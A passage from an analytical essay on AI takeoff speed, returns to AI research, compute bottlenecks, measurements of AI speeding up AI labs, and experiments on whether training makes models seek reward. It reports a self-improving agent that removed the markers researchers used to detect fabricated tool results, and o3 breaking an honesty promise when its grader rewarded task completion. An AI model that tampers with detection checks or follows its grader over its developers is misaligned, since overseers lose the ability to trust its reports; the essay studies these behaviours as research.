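At that point k was 1.0006. The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the immediate neutrons, k was 0.9946. Had that figure been 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Fermi was safe because he knew about the delayed neutrons and had calculated the threshold in advance. Yudkowsky complained that nobody understands AI well enough to do the same.

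The example also supports Ord's emphasis on generation time, since two piles with the same k can grow at very different speeds. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing by analogy. An AI short of computing power might buy or steal more, whereas uranium does not push the rod back out.

The 2013 report is about what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment: how much extra ability a system gets by spending its present ability on improving itself. He described three possibilities:

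- **Fizzle.** Most search problems need exponentially more work for each further step of progress, so the gain from an amount of work w is only about log(w). If w is 100, the first gain is 4.61. Reinvesting it raises the figure to 4.65, and after that it hardly moves.
- **Combustion.** The world economy is full of clever people reinvesting what they produce, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Machines join in and raise the growth rate gradually, with no single AI contributing more than a small share.
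- **Explosion.** People achieved all their growth without upgrading their brains, so an AI that could upgrade its own should grow much more steeply.

For the last possibility, Yudkowsky relied partly on evidence from evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to find. He admitted that this was an extreme simplification. The number of generations natural selection needed to improve ape brains may also be a poor guide to how much research a similar improvement would take.

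### Hanson and Christiano on gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Robin Hanson, whom he debated in 2008 in an exchange later published as a book. Hanson argued that past growth had come from many small innovations, which spread as people traded, copied each other and changed jobs. He thought an AI project and its rivals would all get most of their tools and knowledge from the rest of the world. He expected projects that shared their work to outcompete an isolated one, so no single project would gain a large lead.

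Hanson had predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. Doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions, that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture on a few deep insights. He thought a small team with modest data could therefore build an AI that reached strong self-improvement and then improved to near the limits of its hardware. He expected this to be fast by human standards, but said his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is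 difficult but hardly unheard of.

Another reader objected that improving some parts of a program need not start a cascade. A machine that learned to optimise its loops could speed up all its own code and then gain nothing more from that skill. Yudkowsky said he had made the same point about compilers, programs that can optimise their own code once and then stop. His case therefore depends on an AI that keeps finding new kinds of improvement.

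AI's development since then has not fully matched either man's predictions. The strongest systems come from a few companies and needed enormous amounts of data and computing, which counts against Yudkowsky's small-team scenario. Rivals do follow closely, as Hanson expected. One estimate from May 2026 put the best open models only four months behind the best closed ones. But if AI research sped up tenfold, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it is weakest for the period in dispute, when AI would do much of it.

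Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different case for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth of the world economy in modern history. His main argument was that, because many people are trying to build useful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse system before anyone builds one that transforms AI research. That earlier system would already be speeding up research and earning money.

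Christiano also answered the argument from evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, not technological ability in particular, so large gains in that ability could go unrealised for millions of years and then arise by chance. Engineers look for those gains directly and are less likely to miss a large one.

When the two men debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from transforming most of the economy until very late, so a four-year doubling might never appear. The reactor suggests another reply, because the pile's behaviour changed abruptly at a particular inch even though Fermi's team moved the rod smoothly.

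*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about the economy. It separates narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow abilities need to feed back into research, so AI research could accelerate while economic growth barely changed. Christiano has been right so far that weaker systems would help with AI research before stronger ones took it over. But that alone doesn't show how fast the later stages will go, and his measure could miss an acceleration confined to AI labs.

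### Estimates of returns to research

Recent models mostly build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The number λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, and E rises in proportion to A because better software provides more AI labour, the exponent on A in the original growth equation is 1 + λ − β. Growth then accelerates when λ is larger than β.

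Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which is roughly how many times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. They also call this ratio r, which is confusing, so I will call it the returns to research. It differs from the exponent, but the threshold for acceleration is 1 for both.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the main estimates. They include figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

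| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. The choice of field matters, even within one study. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), highlights Erdil and colleagues' chess figure because chess has the best data, and concludes that the evidence for runaway growth is inconclusive. The chess figure implies that progress would fade. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, draws on the same study but uses a typical value across several fields,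 1.25, which implies that progress would accelerate.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software progress could accelerate if the higher estimates are right. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

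That timing depends on the gap between λ and β, while the ratio determines whether progress accelerates. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly four years.

The ratio may be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting published authors, so their result depends on which papers are included in the field.

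Davidson and Houlden also make assumptions about the size of the jump when AI first takes over all AI research and about the distance to the limits of software. They assume that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and give about a 60% chance that it would then keep accelerating for a while. With computing power fixed, they conclude that overall AI progress could easily be more than 3 times faster over a year and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major change of approach. Much of this speed-up comes from the initial jump, which could produce a fast year even if returns were below 1 and progress slowed afterwards.

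### When AI can do only part of the research

The calculations above treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from progress in efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing).

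An explosion happens only if both efficiency and capability improve. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, but people still have to do the rest, which holds up overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more and more tasks, so the AI workforce never grows.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Given the model's assumption about how research work divides into long and short tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the threshold. Returns to efficiency are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07 in the table, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli reran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from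 their plausible ranges, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and the result is very sensitive to how fast efficiency improves. No runs using the slowest fifth of values for this input produced an explosion, while 85% of those using the fastest fifth did. The input's central value combines one direct measure of how efficiently models run with three estimates based on training them. The direct measure alone would give returns of about 1.36 instead of 1.07, but it comes from few models over a short period.

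Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is at present. They multiply three numbers:

1. The returns to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The increase in research productivity from a one-point rise in AI capability, on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests.
3. The effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at about 6.5 on the same scale.

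The product has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself, so the middle number must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that this number has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. The loop was about 60% as strong as it needed to be. This does not contradict Tadepalli, who asks where past trends would lead as automation spreads, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether self-sustaining acceleration has already started. The uncertain number is again AI's effect on research, and the evidence for it from inside the laboratories also has problems.

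Their model also allows temporary speed-ups, like those in the reader's example of optimised loops. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of the best possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. If AI speeds up one stage of training and not another, the slower stage soon takes up most of the time. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors at METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

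### Whether computing power becomes the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and Chan and colleagues' calculation ignores it for simplicity. Limited computing power may be the most serious obstacle to self-improvement speeding up. A million AI researchers could have many ideas, but they would have to share the same computers to test them.

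Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, for instance through better choice of experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually sets a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They got two opposite answers:

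- When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff and the companies shifted strongly towards it, as one would expect if either can replace the other.
- When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies went on paying for them. That suggests that staff cannot replace them.

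If the second version is right, a software-only explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as AI improves that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion unaided. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. Better algorithms would not remove the limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. Learning from smaller experiments would help, but an explosion would require AI to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones.

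The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used about nine times as much computing as final training runs. An error of the same size in every year would not affect σ. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

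Software progress could also speed up greatly before a bottleneck took effect. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the standard formula with σ a little above 0.8 and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year's progress would take twelve days. This limit is extremely sensitive to σ. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, the limit is about 1,000 times when σ is 0.91 but only 4 times when σ is 0.67. Nobody has come close to measuring σ precisely enough to choose between these values.

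Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes evidence both for and against an intelligence explosion. Some earlier studies underestimated how fast software has been improving, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But much of the improvement may come from a few innovations that mainly help very large models, in which case researchers with a fixed supply of computing might be unable to find or use the next ones.

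Companies could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of extra staff. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

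## Measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research

When people say that AI is speeding up AI research, they may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. In assistance, people do the research and AI makes them faster. In automation, AI does some or all stages of the research without them. In a closed loop, each gain in ability brings the next gain sooner, as in the growth equation when returns are above 1. A lab can have assistance without a loop if, for example, a tool doubles everyone's speed once and then stops improving. A lab could also automate all of its research, and its progress could still slow if returns were below 1.

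### How much faster people work

The cleanest measurement is an experiment that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked through 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Those tools are long out of date, but repeating the experiment has been difficult. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those programmers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence lowers the estimated speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time tasks reliably when people ran several AI agents at once. It thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence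 of how much more.

Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. In a survey about conditions around March 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The two answers can differ because people also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR warned that respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions.

In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code output would increase research per person at Anthropic. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, the simplest formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. The figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up the code that matters least. It could be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding, or lower if AI just writes longer programs.

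Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a larger reported gain, a fourfold increase in productivity from Anthropic's model Mythos. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if, instead of Mythos, it had no AI at all and its employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author considered that very unlikely.

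### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

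METR's public case rests mostly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Way of measuring | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
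| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

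Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old pace before and after it. The unreleased internal models fit that pattern badly. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful reading of the data is less likely to explain the result.

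All these scores come from well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how they relate to wider ability. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy to tell the best models apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders cannot check it. The cuts covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the redactions mean readers have to take this finding almost entirely on trust.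 Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's assessment is evidence of assistance across a whole company, but not of full automation, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that this could come soon.

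### Whether AI is the cause

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and called the guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause: an improvement in training that had already sped up OpenAI's progress may have reached Anthropic later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the industry's acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024. Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents,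 which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

Anthropic's account of Mythos gives some support to nostalgebraist's explanation. The company interviewed the people involved and attributed the model's identifiable gains to human research, though it did not publish the details. But METR already allowed for such causes in late 2025. Its 80% figure is about why progress is still fast, and the evidence for that is in the redacted material. The public figures cannot rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, at least for the start of the acceleration.

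Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI is helping but disputes how much of the acceleration it explains. Researchers who work faster need more compute for their experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With research compute fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Allowing for growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so figures on its research compute would be a better test.

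Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, drew a more dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, their rate of improvement must rise by more than the overall rate does, perhaps 2 to 3 times.
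2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and computing for experiments does not speed up, labour must rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. By now the necessary gain might be about 10 times.

Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the programmers in METR's experiment were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. Tadepalli's extra computing would also reduce the labour needed in the second step.

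The third step is why the assessment does not establish a closed loop. On nostalgebraist's reading of the sparse data, Anthropic's progress has followed a roughly straight line since its rate doubled. A runaway loop should keep bending the line upwards. A straight but steeper line could mean that AI's help is growing just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. A year of noisy scores is too short to tell which is happening. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, which Cotra calls naive, assumes that the acceleration will compound.

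### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's automation of research is plausibly the reason.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it could make the announcement without accepting METR's measurement. After reading the same policy alongside METR's report, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

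Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

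METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February report, which relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents, and questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the usual speed, which makes a threshold of twice the usual speed hard to apply.

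### OpenAI's record of prediction error

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, its figures for pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the release as a first step towards shared safety standards, and acknowledged that it would also give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

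The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

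*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and just under one at the second. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

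At least part of the change has ordinary explanations. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that in early 2026 it could apply two years of human research at once, with computing power it had not yet used. If so, the steep line reflects this backlog and should flatten when the backlog runs out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, even though GPT-5.2 was almost three years newer and far more capable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces, and it may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the earlier line could be too flat, which would exaggerate the ratio of 7.1, but the change came too early to have caused the bend in 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is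 a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

The loss also doesn't capture what models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

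The sudden change in OpenAI's loss also does not appear in two indexes of what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use a long series of outputs. A model may predict each next word better without getting proportionately better at a task that takes thousands of words.

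OpenAI's figures are evidence that pretraining improved quickly, but they don't show who or what made the improvements, so they can't be used to distinguish between assistance, automation and a closed loop. Pachocki thought AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances to pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had to mathematics.

### AI choosing the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so a model could not win just by writing code faster.

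Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts, so it needed about 43% as much computing for the same progress. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is evidence that AI can automate part of a researcher's job, but only part. The model did not choose the eight tasks or the measure of success, and it did not run a laboratory for a year. The result bears directly on the argument about computing bottlenecks, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them and so reaches the limit on computing later. The test does not show how much further this can go, or whether it works as well for experiments near the size of the largest models, where the shortage of computing would be worst.

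### Programs that rewrite their own code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that the company is "not there yet". Small versions of the loop do exist. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that would change its own code only after proving that the change helps. The Darwin version replaces the proof with tests:

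1. It starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions.
2. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring.
3. That agent examines its failures, proposes an improvement to its own code and writes it.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

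After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to generate several solutions and choose between them. The results were worse when the researchers stopped the agent that wrote the changes from improving, so some of the gains helped produce later ones, as a closed loop requires.

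But the system improved only the code around the language model, which never changed, and the researchers kept the tests and the rules for choosing parents fixed. By late 2025, newer language models with ordinary tools were scoring above 75% on SWE-bench's standard set of tasks, so replacing the model helped more than all 80 rounds of rewriting. The tests were also not always a reliable substitute for proof. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from making up results from tools they had not used, one agent removed the markers the researchers used to detect this.

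The design also assumed that agents that are better at programming are better at improving themselves. Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of its descendants' performance. In *Hyperagents*, a successor from 2026, Zhang and colleagues also let the program rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. Some improvements to that procedure, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, carried over to other kinds of task. This system is closer to the full loop, but it still changes the code around a language model, while most of the progress described above came from training better models.

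### What forecasters expect

Forecasts are weaker evidence than these measurements, because forecasters rely on the same measurements and add their own assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

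The Forecasting Research Institute reported very different dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

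The difference between the questions explains only part of the gap. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than mastering every office job, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the institute's milestone for years. But the AI Futures Project thinks AI could well beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is in most respects harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals.

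Timing explains more of the difference between the two forecasts. The institute polled its panel in April and May, months before METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project updated its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The two forecasts therefore rest on different evidence, and the newer one will be wrong if that speed-up turns out to be temporary or to have a cause other than AI. Informed people have also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these questions closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

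The two forecasts probably differ most about the closed loop. If AI progress stayed at twice its old pace, twenty years of progress would take ten, which would bring the institute's median dates forward to the late 2030s. Reaching the AI Futures Project's earlier dates would require a speed-up that keeps growing.

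## Experiments on whether developers can set a system's goals

If AI is speeding up research on more capable systems, there is less time to work out how to give those systems safe goals. In 2004 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would specify the goal system themselves. Developers of today's language models instead train a network and then test it to find out how it behaves, without ever writing a goal into its code.

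### How training produces a model's dispositions

Training has roughly three stages.

1. In pretraining, the network learns from an enormous amount of text how many kinds of character behave, including patient teachers, blackmailers and the rebellious AIs of science fiction.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developers want.
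3. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests or another model that predicts whether people would approve.

Models are graded in training on what they do, whatever the reason, so a model can look correct even if it has learned the wrong thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two programs that both looked correct in training. A game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

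This makes Yudkowsky's problem harder in one respect, because nobody can look up a trained model's goal in its code. It is easier in another, because a language model has learned a great deal about how people fill the gaps in moral rules, unlike the program Yudkowsky imagined, which was simply given the Ten Commandments. Developers don't have to define honesty from scratch, but they do have to get the model to act on what it knows about honesty, including when nobody is grading it.

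### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, whatever its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is a milder version of Yudkowsky's imagined AI that learned to value its reward button. A reward-seeker is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

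Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model was following its developers' wishes or seeking reward. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and textbooks about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. A second collection described the reverse. They trained one copy of the model on each collection and gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Both copies should do what the leaders prefer if the model follows its developers' wishes, or what the grader rewards if it seeks reward.

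The researchers used documents because a model that read the same claims in its instructions might disbelieve them or suspect a test. They gave two authorities opposing preferences because an earlier version with only one authority had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned that European law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leaders must favour it too. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please.

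They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from an earlier and a later point in one reinforcement-learning run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the earlier version, and about 68 times as high for the later version.

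Before it had read any documents, the later version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents therefore changed its behaviour mainly when they taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. It could be honest, but its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly chose what the grader preferred as training went on. Its choices between the users, the leaders and European law changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more suggestible. They also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

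The o3 run was for capabilities only and included no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The effect may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

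### Why the habit might spread, and why developers may miss it

Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful trick. With a fixed amount of training, each trick gets about a hundredth of the practice, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards gets practice on every task. Adding more kinds of task further reduces the practice each trick gets without reducing practice of the general habit.

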